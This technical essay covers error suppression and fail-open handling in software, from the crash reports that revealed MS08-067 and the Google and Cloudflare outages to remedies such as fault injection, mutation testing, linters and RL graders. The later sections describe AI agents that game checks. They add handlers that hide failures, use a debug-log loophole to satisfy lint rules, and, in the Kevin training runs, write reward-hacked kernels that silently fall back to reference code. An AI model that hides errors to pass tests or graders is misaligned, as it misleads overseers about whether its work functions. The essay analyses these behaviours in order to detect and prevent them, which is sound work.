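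Lambert had learned a year earlier that the reports could contain attacks. A customer had reported a break-in through Windows' DNS software, which hardly ever crashed. When Lambert and other engineers looked back at its crash reports, they found that the only ones coming in were from attacks. Microsoft could have known about the vulnerability much earlier if someone had noticed those reports.

Attacks leave crash reports because they often fail. An exploit written for the English version of Windows may crash the program on the Chinese version, where memory is laid out slightly differently, instead of giving the attacker control. Lambert studied how exploits fail and looked for those patterns in the reports.

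On September 25, 2008, Lambert opened a report from a Windows service that had crashed millions of times because of an older, known vulnerability. The memory contained attack code that used a technique he had never seen in attacks on the old flaw, and the version number of the relevant file showed that the machine already had the patch, so the attacker had to be using something new. Lambert couldn't find the defect himself, and he had to persuade a busy colleague to spend time on what might have been a false alarm. After a couple of days, the colleague found a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer without a password and could be used by a worm, a program that spreads itself.

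*MS08-067* by Mador, Childs and Misner, named after Microsoft's bulletin about the flaw, dates the first attacks to August 17, the start of Microsoft's emergency response to October 6, and the release of the patch to October 23. The first worm appeared nearly a month later. In a retrospective published by the security company LevelBlue, Mador, who worked on the response, also credits Lambert's team and its crash reports, and says the team used the number of crashes to track the failed attempts.

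The crash report gave Microsoft time to distribute the patch before the first worm, though the Conficker worm still infected computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Without the crash report, Microsoft might still have learned of the attacks from a customer, as happened the year before. But that could have taken a long time, because the early attacks were few and aimed at particular targets.

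If the Windows service had caught the memory error and kept running, it might not have sent a report. An attacker whose exploit failed could also have tried again on the same running program. Crashes don't reveal every attack, because an exploit that works the first time may not cause one. This makes failed attempts especially useful to defenders, and suppressing errors hides them.

### How a handler removes the evidence

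Most organizations learn of errors in their own software from logs and alerts. Consider a website that lets visitors upload documents.

```python
def handle_upload(data):
    try:
        document = parse(data)
    except Exception:
        document = EMPTY
    return show(document)
```

Suppose an attacker sends 400 damaged documents in an hour, looking for one that makes the parser do something the attacker can use, and 399 of them raise an exception. Without the handler, each exception produces a status 500 and, on most servers, a log entry naming the line that failed. An alert set to trigger at 20 server errors an hour would go off early in the attack. With the handler, all 400 requests end normally, and the alert never triggers. The server may still record the requests, but they look like ordinary uploads.

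Logging the exception inside the handler would preserve evidence for a later investigation. The existing alert counts server errors, so it still wouldn't fire, and somebody would have to set up a separate alert for the new log entry. A patch that turns an error into a normal response can therefore disable monitoring that the patch's author doesn't know about and that is defined in a file the patch doesn't touch.

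In a security scanner, one handler can both let an attack through and hide it.

```python
def scan(file):
    threats = []
    try:
        for part in unpack(file):
            threats += find_threats(part)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "infected" if threats else "clean"
```

If `unpack` fails on a malformed file before the scanner has found anything, the function returns "clean" for a file that it never finished examining. An attacker can cause this failure by supplying such a file, and the attack works if the recipient's software can still open it. The remedy is to add a third result, such as "could not scan", and a rule for handling those files.

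This scanner is invented, but a related flaw has occurred in practice. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the agent framework let a user install an untrusted plugin even though the security scan had failed. Cybersecurity Help rates the risk as low and lists no public exploit.

### An audit that dropped its failed checks

Checks meant to detect problems can themselves fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents between April and June 2026 in one system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs using language models. In each incident, something had failed but every automated indicator showed no problem. The system had 4,286 unit tests and a daily audit of 827 checks, which tested 90 invariants (conditions that should always hold).

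In one incident, the audit's own summary was at fault. A check could end with the status "pass", "fail" or "error", the last meaning that the check itself had crashed. The summary worked roughly like this:

```python
failures = [c for c in checks if c.status == "fail"]
if not failures:
    print("all invariants hold")
```

The audit left crashed checks out of its count and still printed "all invariants hold". By this logic, it would have printed the same line if all 827 checks had crashed. Like the fail-open login patch, it treated a check that did not finish as one that found nothing wrong, but here the mistake affected every kind of check at once.

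A later fault was harder to notice because it raised no error. The audit read the code for each check from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks, belonging to 21 invariants, kept their code in a field with a different name. The audit ran empty code for these checks, which raises no error in Python, and recorded a pass. This went on for months before Wu discovered it by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to detect and seeing the check pass.

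Wu describes an incident in which one faulty automated edit disabled a check in eight scripts without any visible sign. A batch tool added lines to the scripts but left out an import that the new lines needed, so they raised an exception in all eight. Each time, a handler caught the exception and skipped the new validation. All the tests and syntax checks passed. Wu does not say that the validation protected against attackers, so this isn't an example of a vulnerability from an AI-written fix.

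In the longest incident, backups to an external disk kept failing for 60 days. The operating system was refusing access requests from both the backup job and the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned empty output, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal. An investigator looking for an intruder could be misled in the same way, because a search without permission to read the files would look like one that found nothing. The tools now record a denial of access separately from an empty result.

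In one case, error messages from a failed request ended up in a file where the next step expected findings from the assistant's stored notes. A language model used them to write a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Default values also hide errors, but an empty field or a zero may still make a reader suspicious, which an invented story that fits the error messages is much less likely to do.

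A person found about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something odd in the system's output. The unit tests caught almost none, partly because Wu would not have counted a failure as silent if a test had caught it. None of the 22 incidents was an attack. Wu and an AI assistant ran the system and also classified its failures. The figures cover one unusually well-documented system and exclude failures that nobody had noticed by June.

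## Outages and the case for continuing after an error

In the personal assistant that Wu documented, errors stayed hidden for weeks or months. Three large outages in 2025 had the opposite cause. In each, a program received data its programmers had not expected, raised an error that no code handled, and rejected valid requests. The operators, Google and Cloudflare, then promised that their software would keep working in such cases. These outages are good evidence against a rule that programs should always stop after an error.

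### A null pointer at Google Cloud

Requests to Google's cloud services pass through a system called Service Control, which checks that each one is authorized and within the customer's usage quota. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new kind of quota check on May 29, 2025. They released it one region at a time, but the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. They had also built a "red button" that could switch the new check off.

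On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. The database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control tried to use a blank field, hit a null pointer and crashed, and it crashed again each time it restarted.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had pressed the red button everywhere within 40. Most regions recovered within two hours, but in one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. The timeline in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) puts the main incident at three hours, and the last product recovered about seven and a half hours after the start. The failure also spread to companies that build on Google's services. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records a disruption of 2 hours and 56 minutes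 at the code-hosting company's highest severity level.

Google blamed missing error handling, among other things. Even a careless handler might have prevented the outage:

```python
def within_quota(request):
    try:
        return check_quota(request)
    except Exception:
        return True
```

Some customers could then have exceeded their quotas until somebody noticed, but that would have been much less harmful than a worldwide outage. With `False` in its last line, the handler would have refused the requests anyway, and engineers would have had no crash to lead them to the cause. The red button had much the same effect as returning `True`, because it made Service Control skip the check, although the engineers who pressed it knew what they were switching off.

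### One bad file and two proxies at Cloudflare

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its filters gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. Website owners can block requests based on this score. The filter reads a "feature file" that lists the traits to look for. A database query builds a new file every five minutes.

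Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of November 18 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, a query that didn't specify a database began to return duplicate rows from a second one. The file built from its results normally lists about 60 features, but it grew to more than 200, and the filter had set aside memory for only 200.

The filter detected the excess and returned an error. The calling code used `unwrap`, a Rust function that extracts the result of a successful operation and halts the program if the operation failed. Visitors to many websites saw error pages.

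Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that relays traffic, to a new one, and both received the file. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks a bot, so websites that used the scores to block bots also turned away ordinary visitors. Websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected. The old proxy had suppressed the error, and its default value made it fail closed. If the default had marked visitors as human, bots would have passed the filter on every website that used the scores to block them.

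At 13:05, engineers moved two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same fault but did less damage than the version that was crashing.

Diagnosis was slow partly because only some of the database machines had the new permissions. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. They restored most traffic at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services at 17:06.

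The second outage, on December 5, affected only the old proxy. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, engineers were enlarging the part of each request that its firewall examines, to protect customers from a new vulnerability in the web software React. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a "killswitch" that reaches every server within seconds. The tool depended on a rule of type "execute", which runs another set of rules, and nobody had used the killswitch on such a rule before. The proxy correctly skipped the rule and then ran code that, in simplified form, was:

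```lua
if rule.action == "execute" then
    rule.execute.results = find_results(rule)
end
```

The rule had not run, so `rule.execute` was nil (Lua's null value) and the second line raised an exception. Affected websites, which account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, returned status 500 for 25 minutes.

A guard that skips this line when `rule.execute` is nil would have been a sound fix, because nil was known to mean that somebody had switched the rule off, which was harmless here. If nil could also mean that a security rule had failed to run, the same guard could let attacks through.

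### What the operators promised

Google made two commitments to fail open. It would divide Service Control into modules so that "the functionality is isolated and fails open", allowing the system to serve requests even if a check failed. It would also improve its testing and code analysis so that programs handle errors correctly "and if need be fail open". Google did not specify which checks this covers. Service Control handles both quota and authorization checks. Skipping a quota check lets a customer exceed their limit, while skipping an authorization check lets in unauthorized users. A quota check caused the outage, so Google more likely meant only quota checks.

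In its December report, under the heading "Fail-Open" error handling, Cloudflare promised that if a configuration file is corrupt or too large, the software will log the error and either return to a known-good state or "pass traffic without scoring". Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Only passing traffic without scoring is failing open in the sense used here, because with a known-good file the check still runs, on slightly older data.

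Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identified two places where a fallback could have prevented most of the harm in November. The code that read the feature file could have used validated defaults, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the filter failed.

The policy Cloudflare had implemented by May 2026 is narrower than the heading "Fail-Open" suggests. Its software first keeps the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If that isn't available, a component fails open if engineers judged reduced service better than none for it, as they did for the bot filter, and otherwise fails closed.

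Cloudflare also banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers now flag violations. The ban would have caught the line that failed in November. But Rust also has `unwrap_or_default`, which replaces an error with a default such as zero or an empty list. A programmer or a language model could obey the ban by using it, just as the empty Java handler in the first section satisfied the compiler. Another new rule offers better protection because it requires each service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state.

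Both Cloudflare outages began with work to improve security. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that such decisions trade one risk for another. The remedies do too, since an attacker may be able to cause the errors that make a filter fail open. *Advanced Business Logic Attack Techniques*, from the security vendor Radware, describes flooding a login service with malformed requests until its bot filter switches itself off, but names no victim.

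A short search found no report from 2026 of a security problem caused by a fail-open policy adopted after an outage. This is only weak evidence that the policies are safe, because Cloudflare did not complete its changes until April 2026 and such failures often go unnoticed.

### When stopping does the harm

A crash is itself a security problem if an attacker can trigger it. One malformed request may take the attacker almost no effort and interrupt hundreds of other people's requests. The damage can also spread. In a book chapter on resilient systems, Google advises that an overloaded server should refuse excess requests instead of crashing, because a crash removes all of its capacity and shifts the load to other servers.

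Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 850. If an attacker crashes two of them, the other eight receive about 106 each. All eight fail if overload makes them crash, but if they refuse the excess requests, they still serve 800 a second.

The bad data in all three outages came from the operators' own systems. But a program that crashes on a malformed file will crash whether a mistake or an intruder produced the file. After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users.

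Stopping can also remove protection from others. During the November outage, some website owners routed visitors around Cloudflare and lost its filtering. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organizations, including who had approved emergency changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. During Google's outage, some customers lost the monitoring systems they ran on Google Cloud. A crash can therefore keep defenders from seeing attacks, although other crashes reveal them, such as the one that led Microsoft to a Windows vulnerability in 2008.

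The case for continuing is strongest where software controls physical equipment. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default rests on an unstated assumption. In 1975, people used computers mainly for information, and someone who was denied access still had the information they had before. Denying someone control of a machine may be far more dangerous.

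One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. Attackers flooded its internet connection. Losing the connection did not itself stop the heating, but the heaters kept rebooting to restore it, and the repeated reboots shut the heating down. Keeping the last temperature setting and reporting the lost connection would have been safer.

Massacci's other main example, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, supports a different conclusion. Faulty sensors gave the anti-stall software bad data, and it kept overriding the pilots. The safe response was to hand control to the pilots rather than carry on or shut down the aircraft's controls.

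Massacci notes that a US government catalogue of security measures tells organizations to choose between failing open and failing closed but doesn't explain how. To compare the two roughly, let b be the share of requests during the failure that a working check would have refused, h the average harm from accepting one of these requests, and g the average harm from refusing a legitimate one.

```
expected harm per request if everything passes  = b·h
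expected harm per request if everything stops   = (1 − b)·g
```

Continuing is better when b·h is smaller. For a colour theme, h is close to zero. For a heating system in winter, g may include a risk to life. For a login, h can be so large that admitting one intruder does more harm than refusing thousands of employees. As with the revocation service, an estimate of b based on ordinary days is useless if an attacker can cause the failure.

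### Between allowing everything and stopping everything

Google recommends that each organization first decide on the minimum set of protections it will never give up, then look for ways to keep them running. Most components have options between letting everything through and refusing everything. The table shows how five responses would work for a login check that can't reach its revocation service, a bot filter that can't read its feature file, and a website that can't load a visitor's choice of colours.

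| Response | Login check | Traffic-scoring filter | Display preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last known good configuration | Use a stored list of revoked certificates, up to a set age | Use the previous feature file | Use the colours from the last visit |
| Reduced function | Keep existing sessions but accept no new ones | Apply a few simple rules | Show the standard colours |
| Refusal of one request | Return status 503 for that login | Refuse unscored requests to sensitive pages | Refuse to show the page, which is out of proportion |
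| Restart | No help if the fault is in the revocation service | No help if the filter reads the same file again | No help if the fault is in the database |
| Continuation with an alert | Lets in holders of revoked certificates | Pass requests marked "unscored" | Show the standard colours and count the failures |

For the login check, the best option is to use a recent stored list, and the next best is to refuse new logins with a clear error. Cloudflare's login product, Access, behaved much like this in November. New logins failed with an error page, nobody reached an application without authenticating, and existing sessions continued.

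Refusing every new login can also lock out the engineers who need to repair the system. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security controls kept some staff from the tools they needed. The company says it built backup authorization routes for 18 important services instead of making those controls fail open, and that more than 200 employees practised emergency procedures in April 2026. Backup routes with their own authorization checks avoid some of the tradeoff between security and availability.

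The filter should keep its previous file. If it has none, most websites would probably do better to accept unscored traffic than to shut down, though a shop selling scarce tickets might prefer to refuse it. The software should mark these requests as "unscored" rather than give them a score of zero, which caused trouble in November because it already meant something else. When Cloudflare's email filter lost one source of information about senders during the outage, it kept filtering spam, though less accurately, with no critical effect on customers.

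A default is enough for the display preference. Nobody gains access through a wrong colour, and the visitor can see the result.

Stored settings become less safe to use as they age. According to Google's account in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a worker disconnected the wrong switch on July 18, 2025, and part of Google's network lost the system that directs it. The network kept running on stored information, as its designers intended, but it began losing data when its layout changed and that information became out of date. Similarly, a stored list of revoked certificates omits the certificate of any laptop lost after the list was saved.

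Restarting works best for temporary faults, or when combined with a return to older settings. After two outages of its Azure Front Door service in October 2025, Microsoft set a target of automatically restoring the last known good configuration in about 10 minutes. It later said it expected to recover from a typical crash in under a second. A fast restart alone would not have helped Google in June, because the blank policy was still in the database.

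Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* combines several of these options. When a program receives implausible settings, it should keep the previous ones, send an alert, and wait for a person to approve the new ones. Google accepts that the result may be "overly permissive or overly simplistic". Alerts also need limits. In November, Cloudflare's debugging systems added details to so many uncaught errors that they used up processing power and slowed the network.

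### Telling a considered fallback from suppression

A considered fallback is one that somebody who knows the component has chosen, limited, logged and tested. A handler that a programmer or language model adds to make a test pass can look similar, and both may stop the same crash. Here are two possible patches for a filter that crashes on an oversized file:

```python
# Patch A
def load_features(path):
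    try:
        return parse(path)
    except Exception:
        return []

# Patch B
def load_features(path):
    try:
        return parse(path)
    except (BadFormat, TooManyFeatures) as error:
        alert("feature file rejected", error)
        if age(last_good) < ONE_DAY:
            return last_good
        return UNSCORED
```

Patch A catches errors broadly and returns an empty list, and the filter may then give every visitor the same score. Patch B catches two named errors, reports them, stops using the old file after a day, and then returns a value that nobody can confuse with a real set of features. The failure-oblivious compiler of 2004 also kept servers running, but it supplied values without any information about their purpose.

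The tests in the diff are better evidence than the handler itself.

```python
def test_oversized_file_keeps_previous_features():
    load_features(good_file)
    assert load_features(oversized_file) == GOOD_FEATURES
    assert alert_was_sent()
```

Patch A fails this test. A reviewer can also remove the handler from patch B and confirm that the test then fails. The age limit needs its own test. For an access check, the diff should include a test in which someone who must be refused, such as the holder of a revoked certificate, tries to get in during an outage.

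Comments and log messages are weaker evidence, because a language model can write them as easily as the handler. A reviewer should look for facts that the author couldn't simply assert, such as approval from the team that owns the component, an existing policy that names this fallback, or an alert that the monitoring system already recognizes. Some of these facts lie outside the diff. For example, the diff for patch B doesn't show whether anyone reads the alert or whether one day is a sensible limit.

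A fallback also needs testing after release. Google rolled out its quota check to every region without discovering that it crashed on blank fields, and a fault in a fallback that never runs can go unnoticed in the same way. Google recommends recording each time a system falls back, testing the alternatives continually, and setting a "change budget" that limits how much automation can change before a person must approve further changes.

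How much evidence a reviewer needs depends on what the component does. Patch A's empty list would be reasonable for a visitor's saved colours, and an alert for every missing colour would only distract the staff who watch for failed login checks.

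## Trials of ways to prevent error suppression

A test that gives the filter an oversized file catches patch A, but somebody has to write that test. Engineers have also tried automatic code checkers, written instructions to models, tools that specialize in exception handlers, and changes to training rewards. Hardly anyone has measured how these remedies affect error suppression, so most available figures are for related outcomes.

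### Tests that make a dependency fail

The login example lacked a test in which someone with a revoked certificate tries to log in during an outage:

```python
def test_revoked_cert_during_outage():
    stop_service()
    with pytest.raises(Timeout):
        query_service(revoked_cert)     # confirms the service is down
    assert send_login_request(revoked_cert) != 200
```

The two middle lines matter because every version of the code refuses a revoked certificate while the service is up. If `stop_service` no longer worked, the test would pass without testing anything, like the 67 empty checks that Wu found by deliberately breaking something.

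A third test can require that a valid certificate never produces status 403 during an outage, since nobody has revoked it.

| Test during an outage | Original code | Handler returns "not revoked" | Handler returns "revoked" | Retries, then reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate: status is not 500 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Revoked certificate: status is not 200 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
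| Valid certificate: status is not 403 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Only the careful patch passes all three. Requiring status 503 would also distinguish it from the others, but would reject a better design that checks a stored list of revoked certificates and still lets valid users in.

Stopping the service is a simple form of *fault injection*, which means making a dependency fail on purpose. A real service can also refuse the connection or send a garbled reply, and each fault may raise a different exception. A test can replace the query with a stand-in that raises them in turn:

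```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("fault", [Timeout, ConnectionError, ValueError])
def test_revoked_cert_with_fault(monkeypatch, fault):
    def broken_query(cert):
        raise fault()
    monkeypatch.setattr(auth, "query_service", broken_query)
    assert send_login_request(revoked_cert) != 200
```

The careful patch handles only `Timeout`, so the other two faults still cause a server error, but no one gains access. A broad catch that returned `False` would fail all three cases.

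These tests miss any fault that their author did not think of. Tools can inject exceptions everywhere automatically, as Zhang and Monperrus did with the HedWig email server, but their system always logged in with the right account. Repeating such a run with an account that the server should refuse would test directly for handlers that fail open.

*Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey by Ebert and colleagues in which about 70% of software companies did not test exception handling and had no particular technique for doing so.

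### Removing a `raise` to check the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches mistakes. A tool makes one small harmful change to the program, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If every test still passes, the suite does not catch that mistake.

The careful login patch shows why this is useful. Its `is_revoked` function ends with `raise StatusUnknown()`. If a programmer deletes that line, the function returns `None` after three timeouts. Python treats `None` as false, so `login` fails open and returns 200. The original test still passes, but the new test with a revoked certificate correctly fails.

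Lima and colleagues applied seven kinds of change to the exception handling in 27 Java libraries, each more than ten years old. The test suites detected 68% of 12,331 mutants. Adding up the counts for each library gives these results for three of the changes:

| Change to the program | Mutants | Not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a statement that raises an exception | 6,627 | 1,908 (29%) |
| Add a handler that hides every exception | 98 | 20 (20%) |
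| Delete a `finally` block, which runs whether or not an error occurs | 404 | 167 (41%) |

The first row includes every statement that raises an exception, not only those inside handlers, so it only approximates how often tests miss a removed re-raise. Some mutants may also behave exactly like the original program, and no test could detect those. Even so, the tests of mature, well-tested libraries missed one in five handlers written to hide every error. Coverage figures can mislead. In the last row, the tests ran most of the code in `finally` blocks but often didn't check what it did.

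Language models do not yet write such tests reliably. In *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests that pass on the correct fix for a bug and fail on several plausible but wrong fixes. The highest success rate for any model and programming language was 25.0%, from DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++. It would have been 43.8% if the tests had only needed to pass on the correct fix. The wrong fixes may rarely have suppressed errors. Each attempt also had a budget of two dollars, so newer models with larger budgets may do much better. Still, a team that lets an agent write both the patch and its tests should check that the tests fail on a deliberately bad patch.

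### Static rules and the log-line loophole

Static code checkers search for patterns in source code without running it. Bandit flags Python exception handlers that contain only `pass` or only `continue`. CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, flags Python handlers that do nothing unless they have an explanatory comment. A comment like "do nothing, but catch so it'll compile", from MITRE's Java example, would be enough to avoid the flag.

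Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* describes a rule in Ruff, a popular Python checker, that flags the broad catches `except Exception` and `except BaseException` unless the handler raises the exception again or logs it with its full trace. The logging exemption avoids false alarms about handlers that are supposed to catch everything, such as a web server's last-resort handler. The exemption first applied only to messages logged as errors or worse, but Ruff's *Allow more logging methods (BLE001)* later extended it to every level, including debug messages.

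An agent can therefore satisfy the rule like this:

```python
def is_revoked(cert):
    try:
        return query_service(cert)
    except Exception:
        logging.debug("revocation check failed", exc_info=True)
        return False
```

This function fails open and, in most setups, leaves no record because Python discards debug messages by default. The fail-open patch from the login example catches only `Timeout`, so it doesn't need the log line.

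Another checker can make the loophole more attractive. Semgrep's *logging-error-without-handling* flags code that logs an exception as an error and then raises it again. This rule is sensible because the caller may also log the error.

| Handler | Bandit's rules for empty handlers | Ruff's BLE001 | Semgrep's rule | Does the caller learn of the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything and does nothing | Flags it | Flags it | Accepts it | No |
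| Catches everything and raises it again | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it | Yes |
| Logs the error with its trace, then raises it again | Accepts it | Accepts it | Flags it | Yes |
| Logs the error with its trace, then returns `False` | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it | No |
| Catches only `Timeout` and returns `False` | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it | No |

An agent whose code logs an error and re-raises it can clear Semgrep's warning by logging the error at a lower level, as the rule recommends, or by replacing `raise` with `return False`.

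Some mistakes in these rules are easy to correct. In *Fix BLE001 false-positive on raise ... from None*, Kitaev stopped the rule from flagging handlers that raise the exception again, and corrected documentation that wrongly said the rule covers a bare `except:`. Ruff's *Change BLE001 to correctly parse exception tuples* made the rule flag `except (ValueError, Exception)`, which it had missed. Other false alarms are harder to avoid. For example, Bandit and Ruff each flag both the safe door program and the dangerous one.

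No published trial appears to have counted suppressed errors before and after a team switched on a rule that flags broad catches. Sonwane and colleagues measured how well agents clear code-checker warnings in general. On Python code, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 96% of the warnings, but its score fell to 57% once the researchers subtracted the new warnings it had caused and gave no credit for edits that broke a test. A cleared warning is therefore weak evidence of better code, and a rule for broad catches works best for choosing which handlers a person should read.

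### Instructions to the model

Some programmers give their coding agents standing instructions to fail early and visibly. Under these instructions, the model should pass errors up to the caller, assume that data which should always exist does exist, and never return an invalid default. One programmer also has the model reread its changes and replace any placeholder returned on failure with a descriptive exception, reasoning that models often break an instruction while writing but can spot the violation afterwards. These programmers are advising from experience and give no counts.

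Model developers now give similar advice. In the sample prompt in its *Codex Prompting Guide*, OpenAI tells the agent to fix the root cause and not just a symptom, and to add no broad catches or silent defaults. It also forbids "success-shaped fallbacks", which are default values that look like real results. The next line of the prompt is weaker. It forbids returning early on invalid input without logging or notifying anyone, so an agent that followed that line alone could write code that logs the problem and returns early.

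OpenAI probably included these rules because its agents sometimes broke them, but the guide reports no measurement of the rules' effect. The Kumushi experiment came closer to a trial, but its agent received both written guidelines and help locating the fault. A direct trial would take few resources. Researchers could run one agent on the same bugs with and without the instruction, then make each dependency fail and count the errors that never reach the caller.

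### CatchAll and similarity to existing handlers

*CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes exception handlers using knowledge from existing code. The researchers collected 120,000 handlers from 3,200 open-source Android projects and recorded which function calls tend to raise which exceptions. The tool follows a piece of code's calls into other files and has a language model predict the exception. It then finds about 20 similar handlers, condenses them into a general pattern and has the model fill it in.

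The researchers compared the results with developers' own handlers for 1,000 samples. They also ran 100 handlers from four apps against unit tests that trigger the exception. The language-model methods all used GPT-4o; ExAssist and Nexgen are older tools.

| Method | Passed the test | Similarity to the developers' code (0 to 1) | Overlap in intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatchAll | 29% | 0.31 | 60.1% |
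| RepoCoder | 25% | 0.27 | 48.0% |
| Seeker | 15% | 0.23 | 43.3% |
| Nexgen | 14% | 0.25 | 37.6% |
| Plain prompt | 13% | 0.24 | 46.8% |
| ExAssist | 9% | 0.13 | 33.9% |
| KPC | 9% | 0.13 | 18.2% |

Out of 100 handlers, CatchAll had four more pass the tests than RepoCoder did, a difference that could be chance. Its clearest advantage is naming the right exception, which it did 53.6% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the next best method. This should reduce broad catches. In one example, the plain prompt produced a handler that caught every exception and only printed the error, while CatchAll named the specific type.

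None of these scores measures safety. The similarity score compares the text and structure of two pieces of code, so `return True` and `return False` score as almost the same. The intent score sorts what each handler does into categories such as logging, returning and re-raising, then divides the number of categories the two handlers share by the total number that appear in at least one of them. If the developer's handler logs a timeout and returns "not revoked", a generated handler that does the same scores 100%. One that logs the timeout and re-raises it is safer, but it shares only one category out of three and scores 33%.

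KPC's low scores illustrate the problem. KPC always re-raises the exception, so it never hides an error from the caller. Re-raising is often wrong in a phone app, where an uncaught exception closes the app, but KPC would get the same low scores if re-raising were right.

The prompt that extracts the patterns also steers the model towards fallback values, because its sample pattern logs the error and then assigns one. Tao and colleagues chose projects partly by popularity and did not filter out handlers that hide errors. Human programmers write many such handlers, so a tool that imitates typical ones will sometimes reproduce them. Testing the generated handlers with a user whom the app should refuse would show how often they wrongly grant access.

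### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer of a new handler can ask the following. The list is advice, and nobody has tested it as a checklist.

- Which failures can reach this handler, and do they all deserve the same response? A missing account and a lost database connection usually do not.
- What will the caller do with the returned value, and could a successful call have returned it too?
- Who gains if the failure happens, and can that person cause it?
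- If someone deletes the handler, or the `raise` inside it, which test fails?
- Does the original cause of the error survive?

The last question applies even when the caller receives an error. In the system Wu documented, a backup model provider stopped answering because scheduled jobs had used up its free quota. The provider's reply included this reason, but one program wrapped the reply in a general server error, the next never read its contents, and the last reported only a status code and a short phrase. Python programmers can discard a cause deliberately by writing `raise ... from None`. A secure coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) says that excessive logging and incomplete traces are not valid reasons for doing this.

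No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often human or model reviewers detect suppressed errors. The Kumushi raters judged whether patches fixed the root cause, rather than whether they suppressed errors, and had crashing inputs to help them. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, reviewing agents rarely noticed insecure code, but the researchers did not include error suppression among the problems they counted.

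There is some evidence that a good review helps agents correct a wrong patch. Sonwane and colleagues gave agents a wrong patch and a written explanation of its faults. On a set of harder Java bugs, agents solved 15 only with the review and 4 only without it. For Python, the counts were 22 and 20. But the model that wrote the reviews was given the correct patch, so the experiment did not test whether a reviewer would find the faults without it.

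### Graders that penalize suppression

One training project did run into exception handlers that hid failures. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Each task came with a slower reference version written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. In early experiments with a small model, the training often rewarded code that relied on the reference, sometimes in this form:

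```python
def forward(x):
    try:
        return my_kernel(x)
    except Exception:
        return reference(x)
```

If the kernel fails, the caller gets a correct answer and no sign that the new code doesn't work. A correct program earned 0.3 points plus its speed relative to the reference, so this program could earn up to about 1.3, while a failed attempt that didn't hide its failure earned nothing.

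Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model cannot solve a task, such programs may be the only ones that receive any reward, so training strongly reinforces them. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which the incentive to suppress errors is strongest on problems the model seldom solves. Their account is also much more direct evidence than Karpathy's guess, though for a narrow kind of task.

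The researchers switched to a more capable model, but it still sometimes used PyTorch for the calculations most worth speeding up. They then made the grader stricter, giving no reward to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators, which are ready-made calculations. They do not report how common the handlers were before and after. The rule suits GPU kernels, where borrowed code is easy to recognize. In a login function, the harmful fallback may be only `return False`, which a grader cannot ban outright.

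Other graders for the same kind of task check whether the new code does the work. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed rules with a language model that judges whether a kernel performs the required calculation. The researchers found that two earlier models produced more fake kernels after specialized training than before, and that their own training greatly reduced such cheating. *DRTriton* (2026) describes a grader that applies mutation testing. It replaces each kernel with one that does nothing, to confirm that the program uses the original. A grader for bug fixes could use the same idea by stopping a dependency and checking that the patched program reports the failure.

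The clearest before-and-after figures are for test gaming in general. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward whenever gaming was detected. As the penalty rose, the trained model's gaming rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on another set. Removing examples of gaming from the data the model had earlier imitated worked even better during training, keeping the rate near zero. This suggests that filtering error-hiding handlers out of training data could help, especially if models learned to write them by imitation.

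A penalty works only if the grader can detect error suppression. As before, s is the chance that a suppressing patch passes the tests, and r is the chance that an attempted repair does. Suppose the grader subtracts p from the reward of any patch it flags. Suppose also that it flags a share d of suppressing patches and, by mistake, a share f of attempted repairs.

```
training favours repair if   s − d·p < r − f·p
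which means                  p·(d − f) > s − r
```

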